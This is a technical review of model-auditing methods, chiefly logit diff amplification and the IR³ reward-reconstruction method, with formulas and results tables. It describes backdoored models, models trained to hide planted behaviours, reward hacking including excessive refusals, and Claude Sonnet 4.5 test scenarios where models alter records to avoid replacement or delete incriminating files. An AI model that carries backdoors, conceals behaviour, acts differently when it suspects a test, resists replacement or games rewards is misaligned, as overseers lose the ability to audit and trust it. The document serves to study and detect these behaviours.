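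Goodfire describes the result as a change "in the same direction, but larger" and does not call it a reward. The connection appears when the logits become probabilities. For a token $v$ after the text $s$,

$$\pi_{\text{amp}}(v|s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{before}}(v|s)\,\exp\big((1+\alpha)\,r(s,v)\big), \qquad r(s,v) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(v|s)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(v|s)}$$

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with $\beta = 1$ and the implied reward multiplied by $1+\alpha$. Dividing $\beta$ by $1+\alpha$ has the same effect, so at each token LDA acts as if the penalty had been weaker. The formula gives the model after training when $\alpha = 0$ and the model before training when $\alpha = -1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles the implied reward, as in the earlier example with Love, Freedom and Money.

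The formula is older than its use in auditing. Brzozowski and colleagues trace it to 2021, when researchers used it to control toxicity in generated text, and they list several times that others later reinvented it under different names.

### Amplifying tokens and amplifying whole responses

LDA gives exactly the policy that a larger reward would produce for one-word answers, but generally not for longer ones. Suppose a response begins with token A or token B, which are equally likely both before and after training. Two endings can follow A, and training changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each. Training doesn't change what follows B. The last two columns show the effect of applying $\alpha = 1$ to each token in turn and to whole responses.

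| Response | Before | After | Tokens amplified | Whole responses amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first ending | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| A, second ending | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| B, any ending | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

LDA leaves the probability of A at 0.5, because the first token's log ratio is zero and stays zero when doubled. Doubling the implied reward of whole responses raises the probability of A to about 0.74. After A, both versions give the second ending a probability of 0.9.

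The two versions disagree about A because a larger reward makes the second ending more worth reaching. Under the original reward, the best policy after A earns an average reward of 0.51 and incurs a KL penalty of 0.51, so A is worth no more than B. Under the doubled reward, it earns 2.78 with a penalty of 1.76, so A is worth 1.02 more than B, which makes it $e^{1.02}$, or 2.78, times as likely. A token's ratio is an advantage computed for the original reward, so multiplying it doesn't account for this new value.

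LDA can therefore make a changed behavior more common once a response reaches the point where the models differ, but it does not steer the opening words toward that point. The whole-response version would steer them, but computing it exactly requires a sum over every possible continuation. An auditor could approximate it by sampling many responses from the trained model and giving more weight to those with high ratios, though this could not reveal a behavior missing from the sample.

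### Three experiments

Goodfire tested LDA on three small models.

| Test | α | Normal sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned with 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a training run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Llama 3 8B with a backdoor, trigger absent | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The medical test concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on other subjects. Researchers usually study it by training models only on bad examples. Aranguri and McGrath mixed good and bad medical advice in various proportions, then asked the models an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. Another language model judged the answers. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, and it helped most when little of the training data was bad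 advice. Two other prompts gave similar results.

A small $\alpha$ can have such a large effect because it acts on every token. If training made a token twice as likely, $\alpha = 0.3$ makes it a further 1.23 times as likely, before normalization. Over 28 such tokens, these factors multiply to about 330, which is roughly the increase from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30.

The amplified answers were mostly coherent. Some were plainly dangerous and others were merely poor advice. The judge also marked as harmful an answer that suggested becoming friends with the husband before leaving him, so the figures cover a broad range of bad answers.

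The OLMo experiment tested whether LDA could warn developers about a problem early in training. The training was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's answers are correct. Before RLVR, the model refused a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. After the full run, it complied once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the run, it still refused every time with normal sampling, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. After 30% of the run, the model without amplification complied only once in 300 attempts.

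The zero in 50,000 is weaker evidence that compliance is rare than it appears, because at each step the program kept only the most likely tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability. A model that would otherwise open with a refusal 96% of the time would therefore have refused every time. Amplification may have made compliant openings likely enough to be kept, rather than exposing behaviour that occurs only once in 50,000 tries. The medical test used the same rule. Aranguri and McGrath also report this test for only one request, on which the finished model was known to comply, so it does not show how often LDA would raise a false alarm.

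The backdoor test used the model's full probabilities, so it avoids this problem. Cadenza Labs had trained the model to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. Aranguri and McGrath gave it ordinary user prompts without the trigger. Amplification made the phrase about 100 times more common. An auditor would learn from this that the model had a backdoor and what the backdoor did, but not what triggered it.

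That factor of 100 is uncertain because the phrase was so rare without amplification. The two backdoored models each produced it once or twice in 10,000 prompts, and a count of two is consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 41,000. A better-hidden backdoor might leave no trace in the logits to amplify, and Aranguri and McGrath say future work needs a better test model.

### Why the amplified rate is not a measurement

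Goodfire warns that LDA is for detecting behaviors, not for measuring how common they are. It overestimates their frequency by design. There is also no fixed conversion from the amplified rate to the real one, because the amplified rate also depends on how common the behavior was before training.

For instance, suppose a trained model gives each of two bad one-word answers once in 10,000 times. The original model gave the first once in a million times and the second once in 20,000. With $\alpha = 1$, the first appears about once in 100 times and the second about once in 5,000. A user of the trained model would see both equally often, but amplification makes the first 50 times as common as the second. If training had not changed an answer's probability, LDA would hardly make it more frequent, however harmful it was.

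An auditor could in principle recover the real rate by giving each amplified response a weight:

$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{behavior}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{amp}}}\left[\mathbb{1}[y \text{ shows the behavior}]\;\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{amp}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The program already computes both probabilities as it generates each response. But for long responses, the weights can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a few responses would dominate the average and make the estimate unreliable. The formula also requires sampling without discarding unlikely tokens.

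Brzozowski and colleagues found a misleading amplified rate that they could not explain. They used the same formula to recover false facts from models fine-tuned on synthetic documents about five subjects. An invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, kept appearing in the output, although she was not one of the planted facts. The language model that wrote the documents had apparently reused her name across subjects. For four subjects, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the training documents and 14% to 48% of the amplified texts. For the fifth, baking, she appeared in only 0.5% of the training documents but 49% of the amplified texts.

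Amplification alone probably does not explain this, since the same settings did not inflate her frequency for the other four subjects. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that a different version of the document generator may have introduced her at a later stage of preparing the baking data, but they could not check this. An auditor who took 49% as an estimate of her share of the documents would have overestimated it by a factor of 98.

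### How far the difference can stretch

A larger $\alpha$ brings up rarer behavior, but eventually the text stops making sense. The cause is the same as in token rankings by raw log ratio, where extremely improbable tokens can have large ratios. Suppose fine-tuning raises "cake" from one in a million to one in 50,000, while a meaningless token drifts from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$. If the rest of the vocabulary stays the same, amplification gives these probabilities:

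| α | "Cake" | Meaningless token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00002 | 0.000000001 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

The meaningless token overtakes "cake" at an $\alpha$ of about 2.5, when "cake" is still below 4%. A real vocabulary contains many such tokens, and the first one drawn becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Kocher and colleagues point out this weakness when comparing LDA with their own method. If fine-tuning promotes a relevant token but leaves it very improbable, the $\alpha$ needed to make it appear may be too large for the text to stay coherent. Diff Mining avoids the problem because it only counts logit changes on existing text.

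The right strength also depends on how far apart the models are. Goodfire could use $\alpha = 20$ for OLMo because 5% of a training run had barely changed the logits. They note that $\alpha$ should ideally be smaller later in the run, when the differences are larger.

One remedy, taken from contrastive decoding, is to consider only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the model's top choice. To measure its effect, Brzozowski and colleagues removed the chat template, gave the models an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", and had an agent describe the training data from 50 amplified texts. A grader scored the descriptions from 1 to 5. A 4 required at least two exact details from the planted facts, and a 5 required at least five. The table gives average scores over the five subjects.

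| α | Gemma 3 1B, no filter | Gemma 3 1B, filter | Qwen3 32B, no filter | Qwen3 32B, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.13 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 4.13 | 4.18 | 3.64 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.11 |
| 5 | 2.84 | 4.31 | 3.82 | 3.53 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.27 | 3.62 |

The paper writes $\beta$ for the strength and $\alpha$ for the filter. Without the filter, the small model's score peaked at a strength of 0.5, and the benefit of amplification had disappeared by 5. With the filter, the score stayed high even at 10. The larger model did best without the filter, at a strength of 2. A stricter filter, which kept only tokens with at least half the top token's probability, reduced its scores to between 1.00 and 1.87.

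The filter discards improbable tokens, which may include the ones an auditor wants. In the example above, it would remove "cake" along with the meaningless token unless the model's top choice were also very improbable. The filter therefore works better for finding facts that training repeated many times than for finding behavior the model has only a slight tendency toward. With the filter but no amplification, the small model still scored 3.71, so sampling from vague openings recovered much of the information by itself.

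### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and awareness of tests

Anthropic used LDA in its safety evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported in the model's 2025 system card. Researchers compared the finished model with an earlier training snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The comparisons used invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as altering records to avoid being replaced.

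Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than either comparison model to remark that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made the remark more common and often moved it earlier in the response. In one example, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 both went along with the scenario, while the amplified model with $\alpha = 1$ wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic takes such examples as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent being in a test even when it is unlikely to say so.

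Another explanation is that training made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to label any unusual situation a test, and that amplification exaggerated this habit. The amplified model would then label the scenario a test whether or not Sonnet 4.5 had detected any sign of one. Running the amplified model on ordinary tasks would help separate the two explanations, since a general habit should produce false suspicions there too.

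A separate experiment in the system card supports Anthropic's interpretation. Researchers suppressed directions in the model's activations that they associated with fictional or artificial situations. On 100 of the tempting scenarios, the unmodified model mentioned a test over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing some of these directions raised the misbehavior rate to as much as 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random directions produced no misbehavior. In one scenario, the unmodified model didn't mention a test and refused to delete incriminating files, but it deleted them when researchers suppressed one of the directions. This suggests that an unspoken suspicion of being tested had influenced its behavior, although the researchers caution that the intervention may also have had other effects.

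Amplification also made the model blunter. When users stated incorrect facts, it sometimes began by offering them a reality check. Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, and suggests that too much of this training could make a model rude. Here the amplified behavior indicates what more of the same training might do, and is not necessarily a fault in the finished model.

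### Learned behavior or a product of extrapolation

The OLMo experiment is the best evidence that amplification can predict behavior a model later acquires, because the finished model did comply with the request. It also shows that the extrapolation is imprecise. With $\alpha = 20$, LDA multiplies the change in logits by 21. If the logits had changed at a constant rate, 21 times the change from the first 5% of training would have roughly reproduced the finished model. Instead, the amplified model complied four times as often as the finished model.

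When LDA produces a response, an auditor can compute its probability under the original model and under the trained model without amplification. A higher probability under the trained model confirms that training favored the response. The response may still be too improbable to ever appear in use. Training also may not have favored the behavior in general, because sampling from the amplified model selects responses with a high ratio between the two probabilities, including some whose ratio is high by chance.

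A behavior that appears only under amplification shows a direction in which training moved the model, but doesn't show that the unamplified model behaves that way. A prompt on which the unamplified model shows the same behavior would be stronger evidence. It would also help to amplify a harmless fine-tune by a similar amount. If that produces just as many harmful answers, the audited model's harmful answers may come from general damage to its safety training rather than from something hidden in the fine-tuning data.

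### Models trained to hide their behavior

Anthropic's AuditBench is a harder test than the three small models because its 56 models were also trained not to admit to their hidden behavior. According to the post *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, the collection combines 14 behaviors with two ways of planting each one and two ways of training the model to conceal it. The developers planted behaviors using either documents that describe them or chat transcripts that demonstrate them.

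*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two methods on these models. "Adversarial decoding" amplifies the logit differences between the fine-tuned model and a reference, as LDA does. "SVD rank truncation" keeps only the strongest component of each change in the model's weights. Truncation improved considerably on earlier methods for models trained on documents, but performed near the baseline for those trained on transcripts. Adversarial decoding matched truncation's performance without access to the weights.

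In the post on rank truncation, the method succeeded 85% to 98% of the time for models trained on documents and 18% to 38% of the time for those trained on transcripts. An investigating agent had ten guesses at each model's behavior and succeeded if any was right, so these rates don't measure how often it identified the behavior with confidence. The gap may come from what the models can report about themselves. Before they were trained to conceal their behavior, models trained on documents admitted to it 59% of the time when asked, compared with 10.5% for those trained on transcripts.

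It is not obvious that amplification should work on a model trained to hide something. The log ratios from the original model to the final one contain both stages of training, and since ratios add,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{original}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{planted}}}{\pi_{\text{original}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{planted}}}$$

The last term rewards concealment, so LDA strengthens the model's tendency to deny the behavior along with the behavior itself. A developer who had saved the model between the two stages could amplify the first term alone, but an outside auditor usually could not. Rank truncation is meant to make the same separation in the weights. It relies on the assumption that the strongest component holds the behavior and the weaker ones hold the concealment, which the post acknowledges is unverified.

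Adversarial decoding also worked without the original model, with a safety-prompted model as the reference. If the reference is the fine-tuned model itself with the prompt added, the log ratio, and so the implied reward, measures what the prompt suppresses rather than what training changed. Decoding could then expose behavior that the original model already had, which a comparison with the original would miss.

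### Training on the enlarged reward

LDA changes how a program samples from two existing models. A developer can instead train a third model toward the amplified probabilities. Yang and colleagues did this in on-policy distillation by scaling the log-probability ratio, which they call an implicit reward. Their scaling factor $\lambda$ equals $1+\alpha$.

In the simplest experiment, the student was Qwen3 4B, and each teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. The scores are average accuracies on four mathematics tests and three programming tests.

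| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

Going a little past the teacher gained 2.0 percentage points in mathematics and 0.9 in programming. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, so the student's lead did not come simply from stopping the teacher's training too early. At $\lambda = 1.5$, training could become unstable and performance could fall. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the student exploiting tokens whose log ratios were inflated by some bias. The student's responses also grew longer as $\lambda$ rose.

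The reference model matters more when the teacher is larger than the student. Scaling the reward by 1.25 raised a 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6% to 45.3% in mathematics, still far below the 59.7% scored by its 30-billion-parameter teacher. The log ratio between a large teacher and a small student's starting point includes every difference between the two models, not just the changes reinforcement learning made to the teacher. In a smaller experiment, a version of the teacher from before reinforcement learning was available, and using it as the reference improved the student further.

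This training has the same limitation as LDA in the A and B example. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, spells out the quantity it assigns to each token:

$$A_t = \lambda\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{start}}} - \log\frac{p}{p_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $p$ is the current student's probability for the token it has just written, and $p_{\text{start}}$ is its probability before distillation. Each token gets credit only for its own ratio, not for those of later tokens. The student has nothing left to learn when $p$ is proportional to $p_{\text{start}}(p_{\text{teacher}}/p_{\text{start}})^\lambda$, which is the LDA formula. A student trained this way with $\lambda = 2$ would leave A at 0.5.

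The student learns only from tokens it writes itself. A token with a probability of one in a billion almost never appears, so the student has little chance to learn it, whereas LDA can raise such a token to a high probability in a single step. *ErrOPD* (2026), which studies when students pick up their teachers' errors, likewise argues that rare decisions probably pass from teacher to student slowly. This partly protects the student against meaningless tokens. However, *REOPD* (2026) warns that a single scaling factor can amplify extreme peaks in the implied reward and needs separate tuning for each training setup. It proposes adapting the scaling to how reliable the reward is.

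A model can also serve as its own teacher. *RISE* (2026) takes a model before and after a reinforcement learning update, extrapolates beyond the updated version, and trains the model on the result. It can extrapolate either the log-probabilities, as in LDA, or the weights. Extrapolating the weights produces an actual network. Extrapolating the outputs gives a first-order approximation of what that network would do, so the two can diverge when the step is large. Neither is the same as continuing to train. Yang and colleagues extrapolated the weights of their teachers and got 45.8% in mathematics and 61.0% in programming, slightly below the teachers' own scores.

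## Reconstructing a known reward from two models' answers

Logit diff amplification needs the logits of both models. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct an implied reward from only the answers that two models write, using a method called IR³ (Interpretable Reward Reconstruction and Rectification). They train a separate network to score answers, then break the score into readable parts to look for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task well. They tested the method on models trained with known rewards, so they could compare each reconstructed reward with the original.

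### Picking out the tuned model's answer

For each prompt, the program collects one answer from the tuned model and $K$ answers from the reference model. The reward network gives each answer a score $R(x,y)$ without knowing which model wrote it. A softmax turns the scores into guesses about which answer came from the tuned model:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp R(x,y_i)}{\sum_j \exp R(x,y_j)}$$

Training raises the probability of the right guess. Beigi and colleagues usually set $K$ to 4, so a random guess is right one time in five.

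Bayes' rule gives the best possible guess. Each answer is equally likely in advance to be the tuned model's. If it is answer $i$, the probability of seeing this set is $\pi(y_i|x)$ times the product of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x)$ over all the other answers. Dividing every such product by the reference probabilities of the whole set leaves one ratio for each answer:

$$P(i \mid \text{set}) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)}$$

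The loss is lowest when the network's guesses match these probabilities. For that, $\exp R(x,y)$ must be proportional to the ratio, which means

$$R(x,y) = \log\pi(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the prompt, because adding it to every score leaves the guesses unchanged. An ideal network therefore computes the implied reward with $\beta = 1$, even though it is never given a probability from either model.

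In the earlier three-answer example, suppose the set contains "Freedom" and "Love". Their ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the best guess gives "Freedom" an 80% chance of being the tuned model's answer. The two scores must then differ by $\log 4$, or about 1.39, which is the difference between the answers' log ratios.

Beigi and colleagues' proof assumes that the tuned model has the form that KL-regularized training would produce. The argument from Bayes' rule doesn't depend on this assumption, so the same network could learn the log ratio between any two models, even Gemma and Llama.

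The paper's formula for the tuned model includes $\beta$, but the next line and the proof drop it. The network actually learns $r/\beta$ plus a constant. More answers would not reveal $\beta$, since the tuned model depends only on $r/\beta$. The missing scale matters if someone trains a model on the reconstructed reward. If the original training used $\beta = 0.1$, that reward is ten times too large, and training on it with the same $\beta$ would raise every probability ratio to the tenth power before normalization. A model meant to answer "Freedom" 60% of the time would then do so more than 99.9% of the time. A training program that adjusts the penalty to reach a target KL divergence, like the one Beigi and colleagues used in their repair experiments, would largely hide this error.

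The guessing task also provides little training signal for very large ratios. With one answer from each model, a score difference of 10 already gives the correct guess a probability of 99.995%. Increasing the difference to 20 would lower the loss by less than 0.0001. Long answers can easily have differences this large because log ratios add up over tokens.

### Five known rewards

For the main test, Beigi and colleagues trained a Llama 2 7B model separately with each of five existing reward models. They reconstructed each reward from about 50,000 pairs of answers, using a reward network with 98 million parameters. In the table, the Spearman correlation compares how the original and reconstructed rewards rank answers, with 1 meaning identical rankings. Pairwise accuracy is how often both rewards score the same answer in a pair higher. The last column gives the win rate, judged by GPT-4, of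 a new model trained on the reconstructed reward against the model trained on the original.

| Reward model | Spearman correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Overlap in top 10% | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

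The paper's introduction claims a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration, but only Ultra-RM reaches 0.89. The introduction also claims that all win rates are within 2 points of 50%, which is false for RM-Safe and ArmoRM.

The overlap of around 90% among the highest-scoring answers is surprisingly large. If both rewards followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, about 70% of their top tenths would match. The reconstruction may be especially accurate for the best answers, or the measure may not be a simple overlap across all prompts. Beigi and colleagues also don't say whether they computed the correlations within each prompt or across prompts, where the arbitrary constant $c(x)$ would affect them.

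The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, and stayed at 0.89 with 100,000. Increasing $K$ from 1 to 4 raised it from 0.86 to 0.89. $K = 16$ gave 0.90 but took nearly four times as long to train as $K = 4$. Results were almost the same with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

Beigi and colleagues had both models, so they could have computed the exact log-probability ratios and correlated those with the known rewards, but they didn't report this comparison. It would show where the errors come from. If the exact ratios also had a correlation of 0.87, the reward network would be doing about as well as it could, and the remaining error would come from reinforcement learning that stopped short of its optimum. If the correlation were 0.98, the network would be losing information. They could also have trained the network to predict the exact ratios directly.

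The results show that the reconstruction works fairly well when its assumptions hold. The test conditions were nearly ideal, because the tuned models came from KL-regularized training, which the formula assumes, and the researchers knew exactly which model each had started from. An auditor may have neither advantage, and if training used no KL penalty, the log ratio may not match the reward at all.

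### Retraining from the reconstructed reward

A reconstructed reward can rank existing answers well and still be a poor training target, because a model trained on it may find answers that the reward scores too highly. Beigi and colleagues therefore also trained a model on each reconstruction. They compared the results with two simpler ways of copying the tuned model, imitation learning and DPO. Imitation learning fine-tunes the reference model on the tuned model's answers. DPO treats the tuned model's answers as preferred to the reference model's.

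| Model | Score on the known reward | Win rate against the tuned model | KL divergence from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.15 | 18.2% | 0.046 |
| Imitation learning | 3.78 | 38.5% | 0.044 |
| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 4.41 | 48.1% | 0.024 |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% | 0.018 |
| Tuned model | 4.55 | 50.0% | 0 |

DPO made the best copy of the tuned model, which makes sense. With $K = 1$, the guessing task has the same loss as the Bradley-Terry model when the tuned model's answer always wins. DPO uses this loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score, so at $\beta = 1$ its ideal solution is the tuned model itself. Imitation learning has the same ideal solution, so its weaker result presumably reflects limited training. DPO doesn't need a separate reward network, but researchers can build one in order to examine its parts.

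Retraining with the reconstructed reward recovered most of the improvement, though somewhat less than the paper says. Beigi and colleagues report that it recovered 96% to 99% of the gain. In the table, the score rises by 2.40 with the original reward and by 2.26 with the reconstructed one, which is 94% of the original gain.

The KL divergences are harder to interpret, and the win rates and reward scores are better evidence. Beigi and colleagues describe values of 0.021 to 0.034 as minimal, but the reference model was only 0.046 from the tuned model before retraining, so retraining closed only about half of the distance. These values can't be divergences between whole answers, because the reference model would then have to win at least about 35% of the time, and it won 18%. The values may be averages per token, or some may be misprints, since several other KL values in the paper differ by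 a factor of ten between the text and the tables.

### Splitting the score into features

The reward network's last step is simple. It turns an answer into a list of internal values $h$, then computes a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The individual values usually have no clear meaning, so Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite $h$ as a combination of a few features from a much larger dictionary. The autoencoder's loss includes an extra penalty for errors that would change the reward. Because the last step is linear, the reward splits the same way:

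$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + C$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the answer, and $\omega_i$ is the reward per unit of that feature. Each product $\omega_i f_i$ is the feature's contribution to the score.

To find the features behind reward hacking, the researchers need examples of it. They compute each feature's average contribution to the reward on the hacked examples, subtract its average on ordinary answers, and divide by its standard deviation on those ordinary answers. They flag a feature if this score is above 2 and the feature adds to the reward on the hacked examples.

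For example, suppose a feature for unnecessary caveats usually contributes 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.6 on hacked answers. That is 2.5 standard deviations above its usual contribution, so the method flags it. A feature for useful detail might usually contribute 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and contribute 1.2 on hacked answers. That is only 0.4 standard deviations above usual, so the method doesn't flag it, even though it adds more to the reward.

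The paper uses a statistical test to compare the hacked examples with random samples of ordinary answers. This guards against chance findings but not against other differences between the two sets. If most of the hacked answers were about medicine, for instance, the method could flag a feature for medical language.

In one experiment, the model had learned to write overly long answers. The method flagged 22 features, and GPT-4o's descriptions of them fell into four groups: verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats, and padding with lists. In another, the model had become too cautious, and the 19 flagged features fell into three groups: refusal templates, hedging, and phrases about safety.

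Beigi and colleagues gave the method examples of each kind of hacking, so their claim that it found these patterns without guidance on what to look for is overstated. GPT-4o also based its descriptions on passages from those examples, which made it likely to describe long-windedness in one experiment and caution in the other.

### Detecting and repairing reward hacking

The flagged features can also help detect new hacked answers. The next table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a method scores a random hacked answer above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the synthetic test, a model learns from an imperfect reward while a second reward represents true quality. The simple rules, such as checking an answer's length, are specific to each kind of hacking.

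| Kind of hacking | Original reward | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The flagged features did best each time, though their lead was smallest where length alone was already a good clue. In the abstract, Beigi and colleagues also claim a precision above 90%, meaning more than nine in ten of the method's detections are correct, but they don't report how many hacked answers it would miss at that precision. Averaged across thresholds, precision was between 0.78 and 0.84.

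The detection score is the absolute value of the sum of the flagged features' total contribution and the constant $C$. The guessing task doesn't determine $C$, and in other settings a different value could change which answers look most suspicious.

Beigi and colleagues then tried four repairs. Three use further reinforcement learning with a reward that removes the flagged features, penalizes them, or caps their total contribution. The fourth generates 16 answers to each prompt, picks the one with the best penalized reward and fine-tunes the model on it. In the table, the first two columns of results come from the synthetic test and the last two from the test of excessive caution. The gap is the difference between the imperfect reward and true quality.

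| Method | True quality | Gap | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL regularization | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| InfoRM, an earlier method | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Remove flagged features | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalize flagged features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Cap flagged features | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
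| Fine-tune on selected answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Penalizing the flagged features cut unnecessary refusals by almost two thirds without making the model more willing to answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning on selected answers achieved nearly 80% of the reduction in the gap and takes 5 to 10 GPU-hours instead of 20 to 50. These results are strong, but the comparison with general methods such as KL regularization is uneven, because the repairs used labelled examples of the problem each test measured and the general methods don't.

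The method's main practical limit is its need for labeled examples. Beigi and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking, which an auditor can collect only after suspecting the problem. They acknowledge that this makes the method less useful for unexpected kinds. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* lists 54 categories of reward hacking in programming alone. Its test set, TRACE, contains 517 examples, or fewer than 10 per category on average. IR³'s experiments did not include programming tasks.

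The method also handles rare behavior poorly. If a tuned model misbehaves once in 10,000 answers, a set of 50,000 answers contains about five examples, too few for the reward network to learn much from. Logit diff amplification suits this problem better, if the auditor has access to the logits.

### Other attempts to recover a training reward

No independent replication of IR³ appears to have been published. *LocusRL* (2026) lists it as related work on auditing rewards. The closest thing to a check is a set of three similar studies from a group at Imperial College London, which used smaller models and mostly a single reward, the score of a classifier that detects toxic text.

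Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to be less toxic, then tried to recover the reward. The recovered rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy. It is unclear how much of this accuracy came from the tuned models' behavior, because the paper describes training the recovered reward on comments that people had labelled for toxicity. An ordinary toxicity classifier could learn the same distinction from those labels without any tuned model.

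Joselowitz and colleagues also used a different loss, which pushes the preferred text's score as far above the other's as possible. The log-probability ratio does not minimize this loss, and the loss does not fix the scale of the scores. Eight versions saved during one training run classified comments about equally well but gave them very different scores. They see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose among plausible rewards, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know which reward a company used.

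Retraining the smaller model reduced its chance of producing toxic text from 12.4% to 6.7% with the original reward and to 6.2% with the recovered one. The larger model is a weak test of the recovered reward, because even the original reduced toxicity only from 23.7% to 22.2%.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) used the same loss as IR³ with $K = 1$ as one of the baselines in *Learning from Failures*. Their own method gives extra weight to pairs of answers that the reward network gets wrong or has difficulty separating. They measured the error in the recovered reward with STARC, a distance that ignores differences in shift and scale. A distance of 0 means two rewards agree perfectly, and 2 means they are opposites.

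| Method | AUROC for toxicity | STARC error |
|---|---|---|
| Same loss as IR³, K = 1 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on errors found with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on pairs that the network finds hard | 0.922 | 0.822 |

According to the paper's text, the version without labels had the lowest STARC error, but in the table its error is larger than the baseline's. This version detected toxicity better than the baseline but reproduced the reward less accurately, probably because giving some pairs extra weight changes the loss, so the ideal solution is no longer the log-probability ratio. Detecting the right behavior is therefore not enough to show that a method has recovered the reward.

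Patel and colleagues trained new models on each reward. About 9% of answers were toxic with the reward recovered by a standard method, 6% with the one recovered by their method, and 4% with the original reward.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a range of plausible rewards instead of one. They too trained their models with a KL penalty and compared tuned answers with reference answers, adding the data in five rounds. A model trained on the reward from the first round learned to hack it, avoiding toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or stopping abruptly. Training on rewards from later rounds gave results close to those from the original reward. An auditor who tested the first reward only on existing answers could have missed this failure.

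They suggest using the spread of plausible rewards as a warning that an answer is unlike the training data. The spread had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from that data, but much of this follows from how they define the reward. It is a weighted sum of an answer's features, so the same uncertainty about the weights produces a wider spread of rewards as the features become more extreme.

Bou and colleagues also tested a reward for helpfulness. The recovered reward ranked the tuned model's answer above the reference model's about 73% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with IR³'s 84% to 88%, which measures agreement with the known reward. Even a perfect implied reward can't always identify which model wrote an answer. In the example with Love, Freedom and Money, it would be right only 66% of the time, because the two models often give the same answer.

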